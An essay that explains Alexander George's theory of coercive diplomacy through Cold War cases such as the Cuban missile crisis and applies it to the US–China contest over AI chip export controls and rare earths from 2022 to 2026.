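# Alexander George's coercive diplomacy applied to great-power competition over AI

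## The theory: coercive diplomacy, compellence and deterrence

Coercive diplomacy is a strategy by which one government tries to get another to stop or reverse something it has already begun. The first government makes a demand, backs it with a threat of punishment, and often adds an offer, hoping to avoid war. The Stanford political scientist Alexander George built a theory of the strategy from twentieth-century American crises. In *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, Jack Levy (2008) writes that the strategy is age-old but that nobody had systematized it before George. George wanted to know when a leader could reasonably try it rather than fight or give way.

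### One dam, four strategies

Suppose two countries share a river. The upstream country wants to build a dam that would leave farms downstream short of water. The downstream country controls the only port through which its neighbour can export, and makes the turbines that the dam needs.

*Deterrence* is a threat meant to keep an opponent from starting an action. For example, the downstream government announces that it will close the port if construction starts.

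*Coercive diplomacy*, in George's sense, comes after the digging has started. The downstream government demands that the diggers stop by spring, threatens to close the port if they don't, and perhaps offers cheap electricity if they do.

The economist Thomas Schelling coined a broader term than coercive diplomacy, *compellence*, for any threat meant to make an opponent act. It covers a demand to stop building a dam, but also a demand that doesn't respond to anything the opponent has done, such as "give us the border valley or lose the port".

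*Pure denial* means withholding what an opponent needs to do something, without making any demand. The downstream country stops selling turbines to its neighbour, and no promise from the neighbour will restart sales. The policy works only if the neighbour cannot make turbines or buy them elsewhere. If the seller offers to resume sales once the neighbour stops digging, the embargo becomes coercion.

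The line between denial and the other three comes from Schelling, though the label "pure denial" does not. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), he separated forcible action from coercion and listed "deny access" with seizing and disarming as forcible action. Forcible action has to overcome the enemy's strength, while coercion works on what the enemy wants and fears, so it needs the enemy to make a choice. Pure denial also differs from deterrence by denial, which still depends on persuasion. As Biddle explains in *Coercion Theory* (2020), deterrence by denial means convincing an opponent beforehand that an attack would fail.

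### Why making someone act is hard

Schelling's second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, distinguishes compellence from deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, because the other side decides when to act. A compellent threat needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand. Compellent demands can also be less clear, since "go back" leaves open how far, while "stay where you are" does not. The coercer usually has to start the punishment and continue it until the target complies, so it must choose one that it can itself bear for that long. Compliance is also easy to see. A government that never builds a dam can say it never wanted one, but a government that tears down a half-built dam under threat has publicly submitted. Biddle, citing a review of five studies, puts the success rate of compellence at only about 35 percent.

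Coercion also depends on *assurance*, a believable promise that compliance will end the punishment and bring no further demands. "One more step and I shoot" only works on someone who thinks he will be safe if he stands still. Under deterrence, the target sees this promise kept each day that it stays put and isn't attacked, but under compellence it has to take the promise on trust. In Schelling's example from *The Art of Commitment*, a target told to move back a mile needs some reason to believe that the coercer won't then try for a second mile.

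### George's narrower term

George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (second edition, 1994), give two reasons for not using Schelling's word "compellence". First, it doesn't distinguish defensive threats from offensive ones. George wanted to distinguish a government that says "stop digging" from one that says "give us the valley", and he called the second strategy blackmail. Second, the word suggests exclusive or heavy reliance on threats, and George wanted room for persuasion and concessions, including a compromise that falls short of the original demand.

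The second reason is mostly a matter of emphasis, since Schelling wrote a great deal about assurances. Levy raises a more serious objection to the first. He doubts that "defensive" and "offensive" are useful labels, because the parties will disagree about which is which. (The upstream government would say that it was using its own river, and that the threat to the port was the aggression.) His counterexample is Hitler, who in the 1930s made a series of specific, limited demands, backed each with an open or tacit ultimatum, and sometimes added assurances. This was George's strategy used by an aggressor, and it worked for several years. Levy concludes that the theory also covers aggressors, but predicts that they will find coercion harder because their targets stand to lose something they already have. He seems right. George's definition is still convenient, as long as readers don't take "defensive"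 to mean "justified".

### From three cases to seven

The theory took more than twenty years to reach its final form. In the first edition of *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George, Hall and Simons (1971) compared three American attempts at coercive diplomacy: Laos in 1961, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the bombing of North Vietnam in 1965. They wrote partly to correct some officials' belief, drawn from the Cuban crisis, that success was largely a matter of national guts. They thought this belief may have contributed to the errors over Vietnam.

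George's short book *Forceful Persuasion* (dated 1991 by George and February 1992 by its publisher) covered seven cases, from Pearl Harbor to the Persian Gulf. The 1994 edition examined the same period at length. George and Simons counted two clear successes (Laos and Cuba) and three clear failures (Japan in 1941, Vietnam, and Iraq in 1990–91). They considered the results ambiguous in two cases from the 1980s, Libya and Nicaragua.

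### Demands, choices and variants

The 1971 book distinguished between demands that the opponent stop short of its goal and demands that it undo what it has done. The 1994 edition added a third type, demands that the opponent change its government. In the dam example, the three demands would be to halt the work, to tear down the wall, and to replace the ministers who ordered it. George held that each type requires more of the opponent than the one before and so meets more resistance, and that a demand for a new government barely fits the idea of a defensive strategy.

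Levy offers a psychological reason for the first part of that ranking. According to prospect theory, people weigh losses more heavily than missed gains and take more risks to avoid losses. Stopping usually means forgoing a gain, while undoing means taking a loss. But the ranking can fail if the upstream leaders already count the finished dam as theirs, because a demand to stop will then feel like a loss too. The seven cases don't settle the matter, since demands to stop and demands to undo each produced a success and a failure.

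The demand is the first of four choices that a coercer has to make:

- what to demand
- whether to create a sense of urgency, and how
- what punishment to threaten, and how to make it credible and painful enough
- whether to offer an *inducement*, something of value in return for compliance, and which one

The choices affect one another. A large demand makes the opponent more determined to resist, and if it goes beyond the coercer's own vital interests, it also weakens the coercer's resolve. George therefore put great weight on *asymmetry of motivation*, a difference in how much each side cares about what is at stake. A coercer can shift this difference in its favor by demanding only what it needs, or by offering something that makes it easier for the opponent to give way. The offer can range from a face-saving gesture to a large concession, and the opponent has to believe both the offer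 and the threat.

Different choices produce different variants of the strategy. The 1971 book described two, the tacit ultimatum and try-and-see, as the ends of a continuum. By 1994 there were four:

- An *ultimatum* combines a specific demand, a time limit and a threat of punishment.
- A *tacit ultimatum* leaves at least one of these implied. Troop movements, for instance, can stand in for a date.
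- In the *gradual turning of the screw*, the coercer warns at the outset that pressure will rise step by step, but sets no urgent deadline.
- With *try-and-see*, the coercer makes a demand, takes one step, and waits for the reaction before deciding on another.

The strength of a variant of coercive diplomacy depends little on how much force the coercer uses. In Laos, President Kennedy ordered American "civilian advisers" to put on their uniforms. This hurt nobody, but George and colleagues class his policy as strong because the other side had reason to expect intervention soon. President Johnson's air raids on North Vietnam did far more damage, but they count as weak because they came with no deadline and no convincing threat of much worse.

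An ultimatum is not always the coercer's best choice, because it can go wrong in four ways that George and Simons list. The opponent may think it is a bluff or reject it as a humiliation, and in either case the coercer must then carry out the threat or back off. The opponent may also accept only part of the demand, hoping to relieve the pressure, as American officials feared Iraq would do in January 1991. Or the opponent may believe the threat and start the war itself. The American oil embargo of 1941 acted as a tacit ultimatum to Japan to leave China, and Japan's leaders decided that even a very risky war was better than giving up their empire.

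### The eight conditions

Both editions list eight conditions that favour success, but the lists differ. Asterisks mark the four that George and Simons thought most significant in 1994.

| Condition in 1994 | What it requires | In the 1971 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear objective | The coercer knows what it wants and asks for it consistently | Yes |
| Strong motivation | The coercer cares enough to accept the costs and risks | Yes |
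| Asymmetry of motivation* | The opponent believes that the coercer cares more | Yes |
| Sense of urgency* | The opponent believes that it must respond soon | Yes, with the stress on American leaders' own urgency |
| Strong leadership | Leaders keep control of their policy and their forces | No |
| Domestic and international support | Enough backing at home and, in some cases, abroad | Domestic support only |
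| Fear of unacceptable escalation* | The opponent expects something worse than compliance if it holds out | Yes |
| Clear settlement terms* | Both sides know what will end the crisis and how to verify it | Yes |

George and Simons dropped one 1971 condition, "usable military options", because they had learned from the newer cases and from Paul Gordon Lauren's historical survey of ultimatums that coercive pressure need not be military. They added strong leadership as a condition. Its absence explains part of the failure with Japan, where President Roosevelt communicated his oil policy loosely and a mid-level official, Dean Acheson, turned it into a full embargo by refusing licences.

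*The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1971) included settlement terms in its list of conditions but named only the other three starred conditions as especially important. Later adding settlement terms to that group gave more weight to assurance. An opponent close to yielding may fear that the coercer will interpret the bargain more broadly later or make further demands, and precise terms give some protection against that.

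Laos and Cuba showed all four starred conditions, and none of the other five cases clearly showed more than one. This pattern is suggestive, but it rests on two successes. The two ultimatum variants involve urgency by definition, so the cases cannot show whether the milder variants would succeed without it. George and Simons called no single condition sufficient and were reluctant to call any necessary. Levy adds that George studied only crises in which leaders chose to attempt the strategy, which may hide the effect of whatever made them choose it. George and Simons's firmest conclusion is that skill can exploit favourable conditions but cannot make up for their absence.

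### The logic in numbers

Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the target must be better off complying once it takes the threatened penalty into account. A simple inequality, which comes from neither Schelling nor George, can illustrate this.

Let *c* be the cost of complying, *b* the inducement and *D* the punishment. Let *p* be the chance, as the target sees it, that punishment follows if it defies, and *q* the chance that punishment follows even if it complies. Complying is then worth *b* − *c* − *qD* to the target, and defying is worth −*pD*. The target complies if

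*c* − *b* < (*p* − *q*) × *D*

Suppose the cost is 10, the inducement 3 and the punishment 20, with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0. The left side is 7 and the right side is 10, so the target complies. Now suppose the threat remains as large and as credible, but the target trusts the coercer's assurance less and puts the chance of being punished even if it complies at 0.3. The right side falls to 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the target defies.

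To regain compliance by threats alone, the coercer would have to raise the punishment from 20 to more than 35. It could instead raise the inducement from 3 to more than 6, or reduce *q* to below 0.15. If *p* and *q* are equal, no punishment will work, because the target is no safer if it gives in.

The other half of assurance, the promise of no further demands, affects the left side. If *q* is again 0 but the target expects a second demand that would cost it another 4, the left side is 11 and the right side is 10, so the target defies. Humiliation can be added to the cost in the same way.

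Such numbers are not forecasts. George warned that his own abstract model, which has the same logic, cannot predict whether coercive diplomacy will succeed in a given crisis. To predict that, an analyst would have to measure how strongly the opponent wants to resist and how credible and painful the threat looks to them, which George and Simons regard as extremely difficult, if not impossible. The model also assumes a rational opponent who reads the signals correctly. George wanted policy makers to study the actual leaders they faced instead, including their beliefs and domestic politics. He also objected to using the model to explain outcomes after the fact. Saying after a failure that the threat was not credible enough is circular without evidence of what the opponent thought, and anyone can choose a *p* that fits a known outcome.

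### Why apply it to AI

George's cases involved missiles, insurgencies and oil. He wrote nothing about AI in these books, so any application to AI is someone else's interpretation. His theory may be worth applying because states competing over AI may want to stop what a rival is already doing without going to war. Much of that competition concerns *AI chips*, the specialised processors used in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models, and *compute*, the computing capacity available for that work. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China, which could be coercion or pure denial, depending on whether a demand accompanies the restrictions. Some strategists, anticipating *superintelligence* (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI.

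## The Cuban missile crisis and later tests of the theory

The Cuban missile crisis is George's best-known example of successful coercive diplomacy. When he wrote about it in 1971, he had American memoirs to work from but almost nothing from inside the Kremlin, and historians have since learned a great deal more about the crisis.

### October 1962 as George told it

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet preparations for medium-range nuclear missiles in western Cuba. Intelligence specialists thought the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days. Most of President Kennedy's advisers, and at first Kennedy himself, leaned towards an air strike. In the first edition of George and Simons, George explains that Kennedy turned to coercion because he thought the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was a rational man who would retreat if he had time to think and saw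 that the Americans were determined.

Kennedy demanded only the removal of the missiles. He didn't use the crisis to try to topple Fidel Castro, and George doubts that even Kennedy's strong motivation would have been enough for him to accept the sacrifices and risks of trying.

The naval blockade that Kennedy announced on 22 October could stop new missiles from arriving, but it couldn't remove those already there. He set no deadline, and he told Americans to expect months of sacrifice. George classes this as a try-and-see approach. Kennedy then applied the blockade as slowly as he could. He moved the interception line from 800 to 500 miles from Cuba to give Moscow more time, and he let a Soviet tanker through. For the first boarding, on 26 October, he chose a Panamanian-owned ship under Soviet charter to avoid a direct affront. George saw a dilemma between avoiding an accidental war, which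 requires a leader to slow events down and give the opponent time to reflect, and coercion, which requires urgency. The Soviet crews used the extra time to work on the missile sites.

On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles in return for a pledge not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The same day a Soviet air-defence missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba. Kennedy expected that the loss of another plane would force him to retaliate, and feared he would then lose control of events. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that Washington needed a commitment by the next day, or the United States would remove the missiles itself. Robert Kennedy called this "a statement of fact" and denied that it was an ultimatum, but George counts it as one because it contained a demand, a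 deadline and a threat. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October.

Kennedy held back his concessions because he thought Khrushchev would demand too much if they bargained before Khrushchev believed in his resolve. In the end he gave a conditional pledge not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that the Jupiter missiles would soon leave Turkey. On George's reading, the threats reduced the concessions Kennedy had to make but did not eliminate the need for them.

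The threat may also have been weaker than it sounded. George could not establish that Kennedy would have ordered an air strike if Khrushchev had refused. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled that he would first have recommended extending the blockade to petroleum.

### What later evidence changed

George learned of the private promise to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey from Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, published seven years after the crisis. He treated it as a real concession even though the Kennedys kept it out of the formal deal. A bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, which publishes documents from former communist archives, also includes the promise in its outline of the crisis. Most people who drew lessons from the crisis in the 1960s did so without knowing about the promise.

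The Soviet records do more to change the story's timing. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington, translated reports by the generals who commanded the missiles and the warheads in Cuba. Its historians find that the Presidium, the top Soviet leadership, was already pulling back the strategic missiles around 25 October, two days before the ultimatum. Ships carrying parts of the missile force turned around, and on the 25th the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, ordered the warheads for the longer-range missiles to stay aboard their ship and the ship to prepare to sail home.

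Yet Soviet forces kept preparing while Khrushchev retreated. The medium-range missile division reported that it could fire from all 24 of its launchers on 27 October, and over three nights from the 26th Soviet troops unloaded warheads for shorter-range weapons, which Moscow then meant to keep in Cuba. George had argued in 1971 that Khrushchev began bargaining before he had decided to end the crisis at once. This mixture of retreat and preparation fits that view fairly well, but it fits less well with giving the ultimatum most of the credit. The blockade and the fear of invasion seem to have started the retreat, while the ultimatum probably settled when it would end and on what terms.

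The biggest surprise was the Soviet force's 98 tactical nuclear warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 for aircraft bombs. American intelligence detected none of them, and planners discounted the possibility that any were on the island. Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who had helped plan the deployment, revealed them at a conference in Havana in 1992.

Two years later George and Simons wrote that "as we now know", Khrushchev had given commanders in Cuba advance authority to use these weapons against an American invasion. They used this to explain why the prospect of an attack must have alarmed him. The documents don't support so flat a statement:

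- In September 1962 Malinovsky's ministry drafted an order that would have let the commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, use tactical weapons if the Americans attacked and he couldn't reach Moscow. Malinovsky never signed it. Gribkov and other veterans said that he gave the same authority orally.
- On 22 October Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion, but he excluded the nuclear warheads.
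- That night the Presidium considered allowing tactical weapons against an airborne landing, according to notes translated by the Cold War International History Project. The summary of the Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962) adds that the leaders put the question off, at Malinovsky's suggestion, until they knew what Kennedy would say in his speech.
- On 27 October, in Malinovsky's *Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV* (1962), which uses both men's code names, he "categorically" forbade any use of nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow.

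Nobody has shown that Khrushchev delegated the authority to fire tactical nuclear weapons, and by 27 October Moscow had clearly withheld it. But Pliyev's troops could fire them without codes from Moscow, and many commanders later said they believed they had permission. The National Security Archive concludes that the troops would in all likelihood have used them in a first salvo against a landing. Khrushchev had reason to fear this whether or not he had delegated the authority. Kennedy, however, was threatening to attack a force whose tactical nuclear weapons US intelligence had missed.

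The settlement was also messier than George's theory suggests. He and Simons credit the Cuban case with clear settlement terms, but the two governments argued for weeks over whether Khrushchev's promise to remove "the weapons you call offensive" covered Soviet IL-28 bombers, and over who would inspect the withdrawal. The United States lifted the blockade only on 20 November, after Khrushchev had agreed to give up the bombers. Khrushchev probably saw this as a second demand of the kind that clear terms should rule out. The United States never asked for the remaining tactical warheads because it didn't know about them. They left on 1 December because Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy, had decided that Cuba was too unpredictable an ally to be trusted with them.

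George had already rejected the lesson that firmness alone won in 1962, and the new evidence weakens it further. Khrushchev began to retreat before the ultimatum arrived, and he received two concessions, one of them secret. The firm policy also carried a nuclear risk that its makers couldn't see. In American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved the World*, Khrushchev's son dismisses as American mythology the story that his father "blinked" first. He overstates the case a little, since Soviet ships did turn back under pressure.

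### Seven cases

The 1994 edition set Cuba beside six other American attempts. The table combines several of the judgments that George and Simons made about them.

| Case | Demand | Ultimatum, open or tacit? | Inducement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Undo | Yes | Modest | Failure |
| Laos, 1961–62 | Stop | Yes | Substantial | Success |
| Cuba, 1962 | Undo | Yes | Substantial | Success |
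| North Vietnam, 1965 | Stop | No | A public offer, which Hanoi rejected | Failure |
| Nicaragua, 1980s | Change the government | No | Little or none | Ambiguous |
| Libya, 1986 | Stop | No | Little or none | Ambiguous |
| Iraq, 1990–91 | Undo | Yes | Little or none | Failure |

The Libya case is ambiguous because nobody could measure how far its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, controlled the terrorist groups he supported, or how long the American air strikes restrained him. In the Nicaragua case, Central American leaders worked out the settlement themselves, so it is unclear how much the United States contributed to it.

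Ultimatums worked in two of four cases. Both successes included substantial inducements, and no other case did. Inducements are not among the eight conditions, but the pattern in the table is a fair reason to give them more prominence.

The study supports only limited conclusions. It has more conditions than cases, and the scholars who judged whether each condition was present knew how the case had ended. Three of the four most important conditions concern the opponent's beliefs, for which the evidence was thinnest. The United States is the coercer in every case. Both successes involved Kennedy and Khrushchev and came within about eighteen months of each other, so they may reflect those two men as much as coercive diplomacy in general.

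### Jakobsen's 37 attempts

Later scholars looked for more cases. Jakobsen (2007), in *Coercive Diplomacy*, counted 37 Western attempts between 1990 and 2005 to stop military aggression, terrorism or programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. He reduced the conditions to four, which he called the ideal policy:

- a credible threat to defeat the opponent, or deny it its objectives, quickly and at little cost
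- a deadline
- credible assurances against further demands
- an offer of inducements

Jakobsen left out George's asymmetry of motivation. He assumed the opponents in his study would be highly committed, so he asked whether the coercer could defeat them quickly and with few losses instead of whether it cared more about the outcome than they did.

Only five of the 37 attempts produced lasting success. Two of these, with Haiti's military rulers in 1994 and with Libya in 2003, required no force. The other three, in Bosnia in 1995, Iraqi Kurdistan in 1996 and Kosovo in 1999, involved limited force. Ten more attempts won compliance that later broke down.

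Western governments followed the ideal policy in six of the 21 attempts against aggressors, and all six brought at least temporary compliance. They never followed it against weapons programmes, because they had no quick and cheap way to destroy them. Jakobsen writes that coercive diplomacy is "guaranteed to fail" without the ideal policy, but his own tables contain exceptions. Libya gave up its weapons programmes under implicit threats, and Iraq withdrew from Kurdistan in 1996 after a cruise missile attack that came with no deadline or inducement. The coding may also be circular, because a threat looks more credible once the opponent has given in.

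### Why strong states fail against weak ones

The United States has had little success coercing countries far weaker than itself. Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, has given two explanations. One, which he summarises in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, is that a powerful state can't credibly promise to restrain itself later. A weak state that gives in may therefore face another demand, so it fights to gain a reputation for being difficult to challenge. The coercer's strength makes its threat more believable, but it also weakens any assurance that it will demand nothing more.

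The other explanation concerns the size of the demand. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* adapts the ultimatum game from economics. The coercer demands a share of something the target owns. If the target refuses, they fight a war that harms both, and the winner takes everything. The coercer doesn't know how resolved the target is, so a larger demand would gain more if accepted but is more likely to be refused.

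A small worked example, with numbers that are not Sechser's, shows how this can hurt the strong. Let the disputed thing be worth 1, let *p* be the coercer's chance of winning a war, and let *t* be the war's cost to the target. Conceding a share *x* leaves the target with 1 − *x*. Fighting leaves it, on average, with 1 − *p* − *t*. So it concedes if

*x* ≤ *p* + *t*

Suppose the coercer would itself lose *c* in a war and knows only that *t* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and *T*. Its best demand is then *p* + (*T* − *c*)/2, which the target accepts with probability ½ + *c*/(2*T*).

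If *T* is 0.4, a middling coercer with *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2 demands 0.6 and succeeds 75 percent of the time. A much stronger coercer, with *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.04, demands 0.88 and succeeds only 55 percent of the time. The stronger state's choice is rational because war would hurt it so little that the larger gain is worth the added risk.

The same model yields Sechser's more surprising result, that coercion succeeds more often against targets the coercer believes to be resolved. If *T* falls to 0.25, meaning that the target minds war less, the middling coercer cuts its demand to 0.525 and its success rate rises to 90 percent. George also thought smaller demands were easier to meet. Sechser adds that the coercer chooses its demand with the target's resolve in mind, so the demand and the target's resolve can't be treated as independent causes of the outcome.

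Sechser's opening example is Stalin's attempt in 1939 to get territory and bases from Finland, which George would have called blackmail. Soviet negotiators tried to discover the Finns' limits by pointing at islands on a map and asking whether they would give up each one, but the Finns wouldn't cooperate. Stalin could have accepted a smaller deal, but he expected an easy victory and held out for more. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, although Finland lost more land than Stalin had first demanded.

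Strong states may also care less about the outcome than their targets do. In 2011 President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya. Sechser argues that Qaddafi correctly concluded that the United States was willing to bomb but not to occupy. This is an example of George's asymmetry of motivation, which can arise without either side misunderstanding the other.

### Assurance

More recent work gives assurance a larger role. In *How Coercive Diplomacy Works*, Pauly and Weiss (2025) hold that a threat must be conditional as well as believable, so the coercer must balance punishment with assurances and sometimes add inducements. Jakobsen had described the difficulty as having to frighten and reassure the same opponent at once. Moves that make a threat more frightening, such as talk of overthrowing a government, can destroy the reassurance.

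The two attempts to coerce Libya that Jakobsen compares come close to a test of this. From 1992 to 1997 Western governments used sanctions and threats of regime change to demand that Qaddafi give up his weapons programmes and terrorism, hand over suspects and pay compensation. This failed. The same demands succeeded between 1997 and 2003, when Western governments combined sanctions with inducements and assurances. Jakobsen considers the assurance that Libya would not suffer Iraq's fate crucial. The comparison is imperfect, because by then sanctions had been hurting Libya for longer and the invasion of Iraq had made the implicit threat much more vivid. In 2011 Western air power helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and any government that receives a similar assurance now will probably remember that.

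### Why the success rates differ

| Study | What it counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| George and Simons | 7 American attempts | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Jakobsen | 37 Western attempts, lasting success only | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| The same 37 attempts | Temporary success included | 15 of 37 (41%) |
| The same 37 attempts | Lasting success without force | 2 of 37 (5%) |
| Pauly and Weiss | Compellence in general | 35% |

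Pauly and Weiss's figure matches the one Biddle took from a review of five studies, so it may not be independent evidence. The success rate for Jakobsen's 37 attempts ranges from 5 to 41 percent, depending on whether success has to last and whether the coercer may use some force. The rate also depends on how attempts are counted. George and Simons treat the Kuwait crisis as one failure, while Jakobsen splits it into two. He also divides Bosnia into seven rounds, six of which fell short of lasting success.

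Small samples make such choices more powerful. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* (2016) compared 11 American threats from the Cold War with 8 later ones and found that the success rate fell from 55 to 25 percent. Sechser disputes three of her Cold War successes:

- No evidence shows that an alleged nuclear threat to China in 1953 ever reached Chinese officials.
- The naval deployment during Syria's invasion of Jordan in 1970 aimed to deter Soviet interference, not to make Syria withdraw.
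- The bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972 produced an agreement almost identical to one that Hanoi had already accepted.

Without these three, the Cold War rate drops to 27 percent and the decline nearly disappears. Sechser lists *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), a collection edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, among the many works that find coercion is difficult and depends on several conditions. His own dataset covers only military threats from 1918 to 2001, so it excludes purely economic coercion.

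Even if every case were coded perfectly, the selection problem that Levy saw in George's cases would remain, because leaders choose whom to threaten and how much to demand partly by guessing what will work. Governments that fear force also tend not to start the behaviour that would provoke a threat. As Jakobsen points out, those that go ahead anyway are likely to be unusually committed, so coercion looks harder than it would be against an average opponent. Targets that give way at the first hint create the opposite bias, because their cases contain no explicit threat to count. A 35 percent success rate therefore doesn't mean that the next threat has a 35 percent chance of working.

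The gap is widest for great powers. Jakobsen left out implicit threats and shows of force, which excluded the crises between the United States and China over Taiwan. Nearly all the targets he studied were much weaker than the states threatening them.

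## Chip export controls and rare earths: denial or coercion?

Since 2022 the United States and China have restricted each other's access to important goods, and neither is a weak target. No published study seems to have scored this dispute against George's conditions.

### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted both the advanced chips that China could buy and the equipment it needed to make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out the rules. Companies needed a licence to send China the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputers, and to supply Chinese factories that made advanced processors or denser memory. Officials would normally refuse a licence if the factory had a Chinese owner. Americans also needed permission to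 help run these factories. The rules covered foreign companies that used American technology, so a Taiwanese manufacturer could no longer make a restricted Chinese design and ship it back.

The bureau said that China used these chips to develop weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier, Sullivan (2022) had described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*. He said that Washington had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

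CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), a transcript from a Washington think tank, records a reporter asking on 27 October 2022, in effect, whether China could do anything to have the controls lifted. Estevez, who ran the controls, had already joked that his review of China policy would end "when the Chinese change their behavior". Asked what they would have to change, he mentioned threats to neighbours, human rights, stolen intellectual property and pressure on companies, and said he could go on. Then he said, "My job is not to change their behavior." An open-ended list is not a demand in George's sense, because a government that met half of it would not know what it would get in return.

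Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese officials asked the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to reduce the chip export controls in 2023. "Of course, I said no," she told reporters, adding that the United States doesn't negotiate on national security. Since the United States would not bargain over the main controls, they were pure denial rather than coercion.

Two smaller parts of the policy were deterrence and coercion rather than denial. Estevez said he would expect further controls if something started in the Taiwan Strait, which is deterrence. A rule issued the same day as the chip controls was coercive, and amounted to a small ultimatum. American inspectors check whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. If Beijing blocked a check for 60 days, the bureau would put the Chinese firm on a watch list. After another 60-day process, it could add the firm to the Entity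 List, whose members need a licence to buy American goods. A firm could get off the watch list by passing the check.

### The bargaining of 2025

In 2025 the two governments began to trade restrictions for one another.

| Move | Penalty | Demand | Deadline | What the other side conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rare-earth licensing, April | Loss of rare earths and magnets | Tacit: withdraw the new tariffs | None | Tariff cuts in May, and probably the H20 in July |
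| US curb on Nvidia's H20 chip, April | Loss of the chip | None at the time | None | Nothing clear |
| US countermeasures, May and June | Loss of chip-design software and other goods | Resume rare-earth shipments | None | China agreed to resume them |
| US Affiliates Rule, September | Wider controls on Chinese firms | None | None | Nothing |
| China's new rare-earth controls, October | Limits on goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths | Tacit: withdraw the September rule | Main rules due on 1 December | A one-year suspension of the rule |
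| US tariff threat, October | An extra 100 percent tariff | Withdraw the October controls | 1 November | A one-year suspension of the controls |

Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets inside products such as car motors and missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of them. Fortune (2025) reported that exports stopped entirely. This was coercive diplomacy by China because it was responding to something Washington had already begun, and Washington could end the restrictions by backing down. Beijing set no deadline, but the pressure was urgent because American manufacturers were running out of magnets.

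The H20 curb followed within days. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China to stay within the earlier limits. Nvidia (2025) told investors that on 9 April the US government said exports would need a licence because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later, the government said the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". There is no sign that anyone told Beijing what it could do to have the curb lifted, so this too began as denial.

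Talks in Geneva in May cut tariffs for 90 days. The United States then accused China of still holding back rare earths and imposed countermeasures, including limits on chip-design software. After a second round of talks in London, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025) that China would deliver the rare earths and then "we'll take down our countermeasures". The United States was the coercer in this exchange, and it made a clear demand and clearly promised relief in return.

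The administration changed its account of whether the H20 curb was part of this deal. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in June that there was no quid pro quo, and cited the H20 curb as proof that the administration was tightening its controls. In July the government promised Nvidia its licences, and Bessent now called the curb "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Malay Mail (2025) quoted Lutnick as saying, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets."

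The curb looks more like denial that Chinese pressure later undid than leverage from the start. A target can't respond to a demand it hasn't heard, and by July both men had a reason to describe a retreat as a trade. Fortune also wrote that Chinese pressure had probably played a role. But officials may have imposed the curb for security reasons and then used it as leverage in the Geneva talks. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) objected that the episode signalled that "critical guardrails are up for negotiation".

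Beijing seems to have drawn the same conclusion. On 30 September the Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October China announced controls on more rare earths and on foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material. Trump replied the next day with the tariff threat, which came close to a full ultimatum. He and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October.

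Each side had coerced the other into suspending its latest move. China did slightly better, because it also got a cut in existing tariffs and kept its April licensing system. It had also made Washington suspend a security control, the kind of measure Raimondo had said was not for sale. The Federal Register notice (2025) doesn't mention rare earths. It suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, after which the rule would return automatically unless the government extended the suspension. China's suspension also ran for a year, so each government could later renew its existing threat.

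### The truce in 2026

In January 2026 the United States eased its restrictions on selling China Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The seller must show that American customers have enough chips, and may ship China no more than half as many as it ships to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. These conditions apply to companies and require nothing of the Chinese government, so the rule did not formally make the H200 an inducement, though the negotiators may have intended it as one.

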